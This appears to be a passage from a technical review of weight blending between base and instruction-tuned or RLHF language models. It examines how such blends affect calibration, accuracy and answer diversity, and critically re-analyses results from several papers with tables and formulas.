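Because training settings also affect calibration, the paper tested it on 20 models that differed only in their random seed. Averaging the models' outputs improved calibration, but averaging their weights did not have the same effect. The paper lists this as one of two limitations of weight averaging.

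*Model soups* also contains an analysis that helps to explain why the two kinds of average can differ. Take two siblings with weights θ₀ and θ₁, and let Δf be the difference between their scores. The cross-entropy loss of the averaged weights, minus that of the averaged outputs, is approximately

$$\mathcal L_{\text{weights}}-\mathcal L_{\text{outputs}}\approx\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2\mathcal L_{\text{weights}}}{d\lambda^2}+\beta^2\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{Y}\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\right)$$

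where β rescales the scores in the way temperature scaling does, and Y is a category drawn from the blended model's own probabilities. If the loss is valley-shaped along the line between the siblings, its second derivative is positive and the first term favours averaging the weights. The variance term always favours averaging the outputs. It is large when the siblings disagree about categories that the blended model considers plausible, and it shrinks towards zero if the siblings give similar scores or the blended model is nearly certain of its answer.

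The formula applies to loss, not ECE, and holds only when the scores change almost linearly along the line between the two models' weights. But it gives a reason to doubt that blending weights always brings all the benefits of averaging outputs. The outputs of a base model and its instruct version probably differ more than those of two models trained identically except for the seed, which would make the variance term larger.

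### Why a base model may be a better partner

The calibration result for siblings may not apply to a blend with a base model, because a base model has a different level of confidence. Twenty models that share their data, loss function and settings are probably all overconfident by about the same amount. The table shows the result of averaging two models' scores equally on a question with two options, where a model's confidence depends only on its margin. A margin of 4 corresponds to a confidence of 0.98 and a margin of 1 to 0.73. A negative margin means that the model scores the other option higher.

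| Pair | First model's margin | Second model's margin | Averaged margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings that agree | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Siblings that disagree | 4 | −2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Instruct and base model that agree | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

Averaging equally confident siblings lowers confidence only on questions where they disagree. Output averaging benefits from this, presumably because siblings disagree more often on questions they get wrong, but averaging the weights of the 20 siblings evidently captured little of that benefit. Blending an aligned model with a less confident base model lowers confidence even when both models choose the same answer.

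Neither paper tests this argument experimentally. The arithmetic is exact only for averaged outputs and for blends of the last layer. It also assumes that the earlier model is less confident, which isn't always true. In the WiSE-FT experiments, the zero-shot CLIP classifier had larger margins than its fine-tuned version on the shifted images, so blending it in would not necessarily have made those predictions more cautious. The assumption is safer for language models on multiple-choice exams, where the evidence consistently links post-training to overconfidence. Hu and colleagues later tested the idea directly by measuring the ECE of blends between base and instruct models.

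### Blending the models before and after RLHF

Before that, the closest work on language models was by Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They wanted a model that kept both the behaviour people prefer and the abilities it had before RLHF. Starting with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open, three-billion-weight reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, they instruction-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They then applied RLHF with a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. Their blends run from the instruction-tuned checkpoint (λ = 0) to the one after RLHF (λ = 1).

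Most of the experiments used rejection sampling fine-tuning, a simple form of RLHF. In each round, the language model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model chose the best response to each prompt, and the language model was trained on the chosen responses. Other experiments used PPO and DPO to check that the results were not specific to this algorithm.

Lin and colleagues measured the alignment tax on common-sense and school-exam questions, reading comprehension, and French-to-English translation. As training went on, the reward rose while reading comprehension and translation got worse. Scores on the common-sense group rose at first and then fell, so a little RLHF does not harm everything. They did not measure calibration, so their results cover only the effects of blending on reward and task scores.

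They compared blending with a wide range of other remedies:

- Early stopping, which uses the model from round 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the ten rounds.
- Weight penalties, which add a cost for moving away from the instruction-tuned weights.
- LoRA in place of full training.
- Distillation, which penalises the model for giving different outputs from the instruction-tuned one.
- Stochastic moving averaging, which averages weights during training.
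- Experience replay, which mixes pretraining text into the RLHF data.
- For PPO, a stronger penalty on drifting away from the starting model's outputs.

Most of these methods have a setting that trades reward against the older abilities, as λ does in blending. A fair comparison therefore uses whole curves, which show how much ability each method keeps at a given level of reward. On this measure blending beat nearly all the other methods, though like them it still gave up some reward to keep the older abilities.

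The comparison with replay is the most informative, because replay uses pretraining data and blending doesn't. OpenLLaMA's pretraining data is public, so Lin and colleagues could add up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Replay beat blending on reading comprehension but lost to it on the common-sense tasks and on translation. They attribute the losses to coverage. The RLHF data came to 400 million tokens, so even the largest replay set was only about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining text. It could easily miss the text that some ability depends on, whereas the earlier checkpoint used in blending was trained on all of it.

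### The feature-diversity argument

The paper also offers a theoretical explanation for why averaging does so well. Imagine two classifiers that each rely on n weak features, where a feature is some clue to the answer and fails with probability p. For instance, one model might recognise a dog by its shape and the other by the texture of its fur. The two models have n_o features in common. If they work on the same task, the accuracy of each model alone and of their average is

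$$\mathcal A_{\text{single}}=F_p\big((1-p)\sqrt n\big),\qquad \mathcal A_{\text{avg}}=F_p\left((1-p)\sqrt n\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}\right)$$

where F_p is a cumulative distribution function, so it grows with the number in the brackets. The average is better because it can use both sets of clues, and different clues seldom fail on the same example. Suppose each model has 20 features. If they share none, averaging multiplies the number in the brackets by √2, or about 1.41. If they share 10 the factor is 1.15, and if they share all 20 it is 1, which means that averaging gains nothing.

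If the two tasks have nothing in common, one model's features carry no information about the other's task, and the theory predicts that averaging leaves both accuracies unchanged. Lin and colleagues conclude that averaging should help most in the parts of a network where the two tasks are similar. They argue that these are the early layers, since translation and helpful conversation both depend on a good representation of words.

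One experiment divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks (layers 1 to 8, 9 to 17 and 18 to 26) and blended the pre- and post-RLHF weights in one block at a time, keeping the other two at their post-RLHF weights. Blending only the first block improved both the reward and the task scores, and the same happened with PPO and DPO.

The experiment fits the prediction, but the theory explains less than this fit suggests. In both cases it covers, averaging never lowers accuracy on either task, whereas the real blends lost reward. The theory also predicts a large gain only if the two models have learned different features. The RLHF model started from the instruction-tuned one and probably kept most of its features, so the predicted gain should be small. A simpler explanation for the layer experiment is that RLHF's changes to the early layers contribute little to the reward, so undoing some of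 them doesn't lower it. The theory models accuracy and has no term for confidence.

### A separate coefficient for each block of layers

Since blending different blocks had such different effects, Lin and colleagues gave each block its own coefficient. They call the method Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA). The user fixes the average coefficient λ and the number of blocks K, which is normally three, and then looks for the coefficients that earn the highest reward r:

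$$\max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K}\ \mathbb E\,[\,r\,]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k=\lambda$$

With three blocks and an average of 0.4, for example, the method can choose (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) or any other combination with the same mean. Fixing the mean is supposed to keep forgetting roughly constant, so that the method can increase reward without causing much more forgetting.

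Maximising the reward directly would mean running reinforcement learning again. Instead, the experimenters have the RLHF model write responses to the training prompts and keep about 2,000 with the highest rewards. They then adjust the coefficients to make those responses as probable as possible under the blended model. Only the K coefficients change, so this step takes little compute, and it needs no data from the tasks whose scores it is meant to protect.

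HMA gave somewhat better curves than a uniform λ with all three RLHF algorithms. Increasing the number of blocks, K, from three to six or nine did not help. The reward went up but reading comprehension went down, probably because the extra coefficients overfitted to the reward.

They also tried the method on two larger models that other developers had trained with preference data, Zephyr-7B-β (which descends from Mistral-7B) and Zephyr-7B-Gemma. GPT-4 judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 user requests that measures how often a model's response beats a reference response from GPT-4.

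| Model | Win rate | Reading comprehension (F1) | Common sense (accuracy) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34% | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55% | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3% | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4% | 38.71 |

Every number rose slightly. The larger gain in win rate is equivalent to about ten of the 805 requests, which could be chance, and the paper gives no error bars. Reading comprehension improved by 1.3 to 1.5 points and common sense hardly at all. The table compares HMA only with the unblended models, so it doesn't show whether separate coefficients did better than a single λ would have.

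The paper recommends a coefficient of 0.2, saying that this reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment performance, but it is unclear which model the coefficient refers to. In the paper's formulas it is the share of the RLHF model, so 0.2 would keep only a fifth of what RLHF changed. It seems unlikely that so little RLHF would leave the reward intact, and even less likely that it would raise Zephyr's win rate. The number may instead be the share of the earlier checkpoint, which would make λ = 0.8. The appendix adds to the confusion because its formula for HMA makes the coefficients add up to the chosen value, when they are supposed to average to it.

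Tuning layer coefficients on a single task risks poor results on others. Lin and colleagues used labelled reading-comprehension data to tune all 26 of OpenLLaMA's layers with AdaMerging, an earlier method that also gives layers their own coefficients, and the resulting blend did badly on the common-sense questions. Someone who tunes a blend for low ECE on one benchmark could likewise get poor calibration on other questions or weaken abilities that the benchmark doesn't test.

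## How much calibration the blends recover

Hu and colleagues blended the base and instruct versions of eight open models: Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, and Llama 3.1 8B. For every model except the smallest Gemma, they report results for nine blends, from λ = 0.1 to 0.9. They made one set with SLERP, another with DARE-TIES and, for Gemma and Qwen, a third with the plain average.

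Hu and colleagues measured accuracy and ECE on three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers 14 fields, and the model sees five solved examples before each question. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote so that a web search wouldn't give away the answers, and the model sees no examples. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) has 23 reasoning tasks on which earlier models did worse than the average person, and the model sees three examples. They don't report AUROC, so their results don't measure discrimination.

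On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B had an ECE of 0.024 as a base model and 0.533 as an instruct model. The instruct model got 39.8% of the questions right, so if it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 93%. ECE rose from base to instruct in all eight pairs. Hu and colleagues describe the increase as an order of magnitude, which is fair for Gemma, but it was 6- to 11-fold for Qwen and about threefold for Llama. The smallest Gemma is a poor test because its base version scored 11.2%, hardly better than guessing among ten options.

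### The share recovered

Because the models lose different amounts of calibration, it helps to express what a blend regains as a share of the loss:

$$R(\lambda)=\frac{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{instruct}}-\mathrm{ECE}_{\lambda}}{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{instruct}}-\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{base}}}$$

A share of 0% means the blend is as badly calibrated as the instruct model, and 100% means it is as well calibrated as the base model. For Gemma 3 12B at λ = 0.5, the share is (0.533 − 0.265)/(0.533 − 0.024), or 53%. These are the results of all its SLERP blends on MMLU-Pro:

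| λ | Accuracy | ECE | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 0.079 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.125 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 71% |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 53% |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 0.311 | 44% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.395 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 20% |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 0% |

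Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, each step of 0.1 adds about 0.045 to the ECE, so no small change in λ within that range sharply improves calibration. The blend at λ = 0.5 recovers half of the lost calibration, but its confidence still differs from its accuracy by 27 points on average.

On this benchmark, accuracy and calibration both get worse as λ rises above 0.4. The reason to choose a higher λ is that the blend follows instructions better.

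The blending method makes little difference here either. At λ = 0.5, the plain average of Gemma 3 12B recovers 52% and DARE-TIES recovers 49%. In the October 2025 version of the paper, Hu and colleagues give the density of the DARE-TIES blends as 0.9, which means that DARE-TIES dropped only a tenth of the weight changes. The final version omits the density.

The choice of model matters much more. This table gives the ECE of the SLERP blends on MMLU-Pro:

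| Model | Base | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.9 | Instruct | Recovered at 0.5 | Recovered at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.024 | 0.272 | 0.468 | 0.527 | 0.642 | 60% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.024 | 0.265 | 0.395 | 0.430 | 0.533 | 53% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.037 | 0.219 | 0.312 | 0.341 | 0.478 | 59% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.172 | 0.326 | 79% | 57% |
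| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.044 | 0.122 | 0.224 | 0.267 | 0.469 | 82% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.063 | 0.148 | 0.231 | 0.277 | 0.451 | 78% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.191 | 108% | 96% |

Llama's equal blend has a slightly lower ECE than the base model, which is why the share of lost calibration it recovers can exceed 100%. Even at λ = 0.9, Llama recovers nearly all of the loss, while the Gemma models recover between a fifth and a third.

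Results on the other two benchmarks, GPQA and BBH, are similar but less consistent. The equal blend of Gemma 3 12B recovers 59% on both. The Qwen2.5 7B blend recovers 66% on GPQA and 53% on BBH, below its 78% on MMLU-Pro. Llama at λ = 0.9 recovers 92% on GPQA and 72% on BBH. Blending made calibration worse in one case, raising the ECE of Qwen2.5 3B on GPQA from 0.347 for the instruct model to 0.379 for the blend at λ = 0.9.

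### The jump just before the instruct model

Moving Llama's weights a tenth of the way back to the base model (λ = 0.9) restores 96% of its calibration. If ECE changed steadily with λ, this blend would recover only about 10%, but all seven models recover more than that on MMLU-Pro. They do so because ECE rises gradually up to λ = 0.9 and then jumps, as the table shows. For Gemma 3 27B, ECE increases by 0.029 from λ = 0.8 to 0.9 and by 0.137 from 0.9 to the instruct model. For Llama, the increases are 0.005 and 0.127.

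There is no comparable jump at the base end, and the steep rise does not continue past the instruct model. When Hu and colleagues extrapolated Gemma 3 12B to λ = 1.1, its ECE rose only from 0.533 to 0.548. If the weights alone caused the jump, the curve would have to steepen abruptly just before λ = 1 and flatten right after it, in seven models from three developers. Such a kink is possible even though a network's outputs change continuously with its weights, but it seems more likely that something other than the weights differed between the runs of the blends and those of the instruct models.

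The chat template is the most obvious possible cause, but Hu and colleagues don't mention one. They say they followed the standard configurations of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* tells users to add the chat template for instruction models and to present the solved examples as earlier turns of the conversation. If Hu and colleagues did this for the instruct models but gave the blends the base model's plain prompt, the last step on the curve reflects a change in the prompt as well as in the weights.

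This explanation also has a problem, because the template's known effect is too small. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it added less than 0.05 to the ECE in each of their six models, while the jumps here are between 0.10 and 0.20. They used MMLU, though, and the effect could be larger on MMLU-Pro with its ten options and five examples. Running the instruct model through the merging software as a "blend" at λ = 1 and evaluating it exactly like the others would settle the matter.

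How much this matters depends on the model. Continuing the trend of the Gemma 3 12B blends to λ = 1 gives an ECE of about 0.47, while Hu and colleagues measured 0.533. With 0.47 as the endpoint, the equal blend recovers 46% of the loss, close to the 53% from the measured endpoint, but the blend at λ = 0.9 recovers only 9%. For Llama the trend leads to about 0.07, which would leave almost no loss to recover, and the 96% would mostly reflect other differences between the runs. That estimate may understate the loss, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did find some damage to Llama 3.1 8B on a plain prompt. The share recovered at λ = 0.5 is therefore much more reliable than the share at 0.9, and Gemma's figures are more reliable than Llama's.

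### Do the blends beat both parents?

Hu and colleagues claim that blending consistently produces models that are more accurate than both parents and much better calibrated than the instruct model. They describe such blends as Pareto-superior. One model is Pareto-superior to another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

The gain they emphasise, more than 4 points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro for the two largest Gemma models, is a gain over the instruct model. But the instruct models were the weaker parents in both cases, because post-training had lowered their accuracy. This table uses the best of the nine SLERP blends for each model:

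| Model | Base | Instruct | Best blend | Gain over instruct | Gain over better parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 30.6% (λ = 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 44.3% (λ = 0.4) | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 51.9% (λ = 0.5) | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 29.4% (λ = 0.8) | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 37.8% (λ = 0.9) | 5.1 | 5.1 |
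| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 45.8% (λ = 0.7) | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% (λ = 0.9) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Blending improves accuracy over the better parent by about 2 points for Gemma 3 12B and 2.5 for Gemma 3 27B. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5 3B, is the least reliable. That model's accuracy climbs gradually to 37.8% at λ = 0.9 and then drops by 5 points at the instruct model, which looks like the same break in conditions that shows up in ECE. If the instruct model had followed the blends' trend, it would have scored about 38% and the gain would have disappeared. The Gemma gains are safer because they are measured against the base model, so a problem with the instruct runs doesn't affect them.

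Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so an accuracy of 44% has a standard error of 0.45 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 0.64 points, and probably less, because a blend and its parent tend to get the same questions wrong. The larger Gemma models gain 1.9 and 2.5 points over their base versions, which is three to four times that limit, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

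GPQA is much smaller. According to Hugging Face, its leaderboard combined three sets of GPQA questions, called extended (546 questions), main (448) and diamond (198). The GPQA scores of Hu and colleagues correspond to whole numbers of right answers out of the total, 1,192. But the extended set contains the main set, which contains the diamond set, so there are only 546 different questions, and the most strictly vetted ones count three times. Allowing for this, the standard error of a score around 35% is about 2.1 points. The best blend beats the better parent by 0.3 to 1.9 points across the seven models, so none of the gains on GPQA is clearly distinguishable from zero. Hu and colleagues highlight the Llama blend at λ = 0.7, which scored 33.0% against 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the instruct model. Its lead over the base model is 18 answers out of 1,192, including repeats.

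Taking the best of nine blends also flatters the method. Hu and colleagues describe no separate set of questions for choosing λ, and they seem to have read the best coefficient off the test results themselves. Whichever blend happened to be lucky on those questions then counts as the best. They do recommend a default of λ = 0.5, which they say generalises well across benchmarks, and using it for every model avoids the problem. The table shows how many points the SLERP blend at 0.5 gains or loses against the better parent:

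| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.8 | −1.7 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.7 | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2.5 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.3 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +3.6 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.9 | −0.3 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

The equal blend beats both parents in 12 of the 21 cases, so "consistently" is too strong a word. Half of those 12 cases are on MMLU-Pro, and only two are on BBH, both with Qwen models. Choosing a different λ doesn't make the claim hold on BBH, because no blend of Gemma 3 4B or 12B by any of the three methods matches the instruct model's accuracy there.

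On MMLU-Pro, the equal blend of each Gemma and Qwen model has higher accuracy and a much lower ECE than the instruct model. Someone who only wants a model to answer knowledge questions of this kind would lose nothing by switching to the blend. Most blends are more accurate than the base model but somewhat less well calibrated. The exceptions are the Llama blends from λ = 0.1 to 0.7 on MMLU-Pro and the Gemma 3 27B blends at λ = 0.1 and 0.2 on BBH, which have both higher accuracy and a lower ECE than the base model.

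### Larger models

Hu and colleagues report that blending becomes more effective as models grow. For Gemma on MMLU-Pro, the gain over the better parent rises with size, from 0.8 points at 4B to 1.9 at 12B and 2.5 at 27B. In the Qwen family, the middle size has the best result, but as noted, that result may be spurious. Without it, the gain rises from 0.6 points at 1.5B to 2.3 at 7B. This is weak evidence for a trend because it covers only two families and a few sizes, none above 27 billion weights.

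The trend also applies only to accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, an equal blend recovers 60%, 53% and 59% of the calibration for the three Gemma sizes and 79%, 82% and 78% for the three Qwen sizes, with no consistent trend by size. In the Gemma family, larger instruct models start with a lower ECE, and their blends also end up with a lower ECE.

Another part of the claim is that the best λ settles at around 0.4 to 0.5 for large models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. That is true of Gemma on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, the best λ for SLERP blends is 0.2 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.7 for Gemma 3 27B, as one would expect if the blends were nearly equal and the differences between them were mostly noise. On MMLU-Pro, the best λ is 0.7 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.9 for Llama.

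### Going past the instruct model

Blending adds a fraction of the task vector to the base model, but one could also add more than the whole vector. Hu and colleagues added up to twice the task vector to the base Gemma 3 12B to see whether exaggerating the effects of post-training would make the model more capable.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | BBH accuracy | BBH ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
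| 1 (instruct) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 63.3% | 0.325 |
| 1.1 | 38.4% | 0.548 | 62.8% | 0.339 |
| 1.2 | 36.7% | 0.565 | 61.7% | 0.354 |
| 1.5 | 29.5% | 0.608 | 57.2% | 0.401 |
| 2 | 11.6% | 0.672 | 31.7% | 0.612 |

Past λ = 1, accuracy and calibration both get worse at every step, slowly at first and then quickly, and at λ = 2 the model is close to guessing on MMLU-Pro. Hu and colleagues say that the model becomes more overconfident. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy does grow, but the confidence itself probably fell. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so at λ = 2 it was at most 0.79 on MMLU-Pro, compared with roughly 0.93 for the instruct model. The ECE kept rising because accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the increase past λ = 1 is mostly a symptom of the model breaking down. Between λ = 0 and λ = 1, accuracy barely moves and the change in ECE comes from confidence.

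### More varied answers

Post-training also makes a model's answers less varied. An instruct model asked repeatedly for a short story idea may return the same one each time. Hu and colleagues used NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, to test whether blending helps. It counts the distinct answers a model gives to each prompt and scores their utility, which combines novelty with quality. They tested only one model, Gemma 3 12B, on a selected subset of the prompts. The base model gave varied answers of low quality, and the instruct model repeated itself. Some blends did well on both measures. The results appear in one plot without a table or error bars, so they are suggestive at best.

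They also tested the models on SimBench, a benchmark that Hu built with other colleagues from 20 social-science datasets. A model has to predict how a group's answers divide among the options, on subjects from moral dilemmas to economic choices. Overconfidence should lower the score, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option can't represent a group whose members disagree. The base model scored 7.7, the instruct model 18.2 and the best blend 20.4. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that restoring calibration improves performance.

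The scores only partly support that. Of the two blended models, the base model is better calibrated on the exam questions, but it did by far the worst on SimBench, so SimBench must depend heavily on something that post-training provides, perhaps simply understanding the task. The blend's gain of 2.2 points over the instruct model could come from its softer probabilities or from any other difference between the two. Hu and colleagues don't give the λ of the winning blend or say which model it came from. The blend also has the same advantage of being the best of several.

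### A test on self-trained models

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, have since tried blending as a remedy after a different kind of training, self-training for mathematics. In the standard method, STaR, the model trains in repeated rounds on only those of its own solutions that reach the correct answer. Yeom and colleagues argue that because the model never trains on its failures, it doesn't learn to tell good reasoning from bad and becomes overconfident. Their method, EpiCaR, also trains the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution is correct, using failed attempts as examples of "no".

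They compared this with blending the trained model and the model from before self-training, following Hu and colleagues and trying λ in steps of 0.2. To read confidence they asked each model whether its own answer was correct, much as in P(True), and took the probability of "yes" as a share of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems. These are the results for the STaR models, with one blend for each, before any temperature scaling:

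| Model | ECE before self-training | ECE after STaR | ECE of blend | Accuracy after STaR | Accuracy of blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.377 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.492 | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.111 | 38.2% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.240 | 43.2% | 42.6% |
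| Qwen3 8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.190 | 49.5% | 48.1% |

Blending changed calibration little and sometimes made it worse. STaR clearly damaged calibration only in Qwen3 4B, where the blend recovered 18% of the lost calibration. For Qwen3 8B, the blend had a higher ECE than the STaR model.

Before self-training, Llama 3 8B solved 13% of the problems and had an ECE of 0.496, so blending it back in could not make any model well calibrated. STaR slightly improved Qwen3 8B's calibration, and blending undid part of that improvement. Of the twelve blends, including those with EpiCaR models, nine have an ECE between those of their two parents or equal to one of them. Blending therefore moves calibration towards that of the earlier model, whether better or worse, and the gains that Hu and colleagues found depend on the base models' low ECE on multiple-choice questions.

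The blend also had little training to undo. Yeom and colleagues trained with LoRA for three rounds, and the accuracy of the Llama models moved by no more than 0.2 points, so the two models they blended were probably almost the same. Their test is therefore too different from the experiments on full post-training to contradict them. It does show that blending doesn't always restore calibration, and that the earlier checkpoint needs to be well calibrated on the kind of question and the measure of confidence that the user cares about.

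Blending the EpiCaR models raised ECE in three of the six and lowered it in the other three. The largest drop was for Qwen3 1.7B, from 0.297 to 0.161, and the largest rise was for Llama 3 3B, from 0.108 to 0.167. Yeom and colleagues also report AUROC, which Hu and colleagues don't. It changed little for the STaR models, by between −0.017 and +0.027, but fell in five of the six EpiCaR models, most of all in Qwen3 1.7B, from 0.637 to 0.543. EpiCaR had taught these models to recognise their own mistakes, and blending them with a checkpoint that had never learned this removed part of the skill.

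## Why blending lowers confidence, and how it differs from raising the temperature

Blending restores calibration by reversing a rise in confidence. Hu and colleagues found that the average confidence of the Gemma 3 models on GPQA, which has four options per question, rose from about 40% in the base models to over 90% in the instruct models. Accuracy barely changed, going from 34.7% to 33.6% for Gemma 3 12B.

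### How training inflates confidence

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, explain how both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss keeps falling after the model has learned the right answer. If the model scores the right one of two options 3 points higher, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻³), or 0.049. Doubling all the scores reduces the loss to 0.002 without changing any answers, but it also makes the model more confident in its wrong answers to new questions.

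Earlier work proved that, for a linear classifier whose training examples can be perfectly separated, this growth never stops and the probabilities approach 0 or 1. Dang and colleagues trained such a classifier and saw the same drift on test examples. They suggest that something similar happens in large language models, but don't prove it.

Their analysis of reinforcement learning uses a model that chooses among several equally good answers and one bad one. They prove that two standard algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, eventually put all the probability on a single good answer. Whichever answer happens to get rewarded early becomes more likely, so the model produces it more often and gets rewarded for it again. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, REINFORCE keeps the good answers in their original proportions, so three answers that began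 at 50%, 30% and 15% stay in the ratio 50:30:15. The penalty can't restore variety that an earlier stage of training removed.

This toy problem explains the loss of variety better than it explains overconfidence on GPQA, because it has many good answers and an exam question has one.

### A blend as an average of scores

A simple approximation shows how blending brings confidence back down. As with the CLIP models, if the output scores change linearly between the two checkpoints, the blend's score for option j is the weighted average of theirs:

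$$z_{\lambda,j}=(1-\lambda)\,z_{0,j}+\lambda\,z_{1,j}$$

A model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. The probability of option j is therefore proportional to e raised to its score, and the average of the scores becomes a product of powers:

$$p_{\lambda,j}=\frac{p_{0,j}^{\,1-\lambda}\;p_{1,j}^{\,\lambda}}{\sum_k p_{0,k}^{\,1-\lambda}\;p_{1,k}^{\,\lambda}}$$

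At λ = 0.5 this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option, taking the square root and rescaling so that the results add up to one. Here is a question on which both models prefer option A:

| Option | Base | Instruct | Square root of product | Blend, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.616 | 78.3% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.095 | 12.0% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 5.7% |
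| D | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 4.0% |

The blend is 78% confident. Averaging the two models' probabilities would give 67.5%, so the blend stays closer to the more confident model. This is one reason an equal blend recovers only part of the lost calibration.

Blending can also change the answer. In the next example the instruct model narrowly prefers A and the base model clearly prefers B:

| Option | Base | Instruct | Blend, λ = 0.5 |
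|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.55 | 36.7% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.43 | 56.3% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 3.5% |
| D | 0.10 | 0.01 | 3.5% |

The equal blend chooses B and would choose A only if λ were above about 0.82. As with the CLIP models, an equal blend gives the answer of whichever model has the larger margin, so the base model changes the answer mostly on questions where the instruct model's margin is small.

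The blend can even choose an option that neither model ranks first. Suppose the base model gives options A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10, and the instruct model gives them 0.05, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.02. The base model chooses A and the instruct model chooses B, but the equal blend gives C 0.52, because both models give C a fairly high probability and each gives the other's top choice only 0.05. If C is correct, the blend answers correctly even though both original models are wrong. Hu and colleagues say they have no formal theory of why some blends are more accurate than both original models. Such compromises may be part of the reason, but nobody has counted how often they occur.

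### Where the approximation fails

The approximation should work best when post-training has changed the weights only slightly. When the model generates an answer, the approximation applies to the choice of each token, not to the answer as a whole, because the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one at every step.

The formula fails beyond λ = 1. At λ = 2, it predicts 99.8% confidence for the first example, but Gemma 3 12B, extrapolated that far, was at most 79% confident on MMLU-Pro.

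We can roughly check the formula for blends between the two checkpoints using the GPQA results for Gemma 3 12B. The second column of the table gives accuracy plus ECE, which is the upper limit on average confidence. The other columns give the formula's predicted confidence for a typical question on which both models choose the same answer, starting from 39% in the base model. For such a question, the log-odds of that answer change almost linearly with λ.

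| λ | Measured (at most) | Formula, instruct at 93% | Formula, instruct at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 61% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.7 | 72% | 84% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 93% | 93% | 85% |

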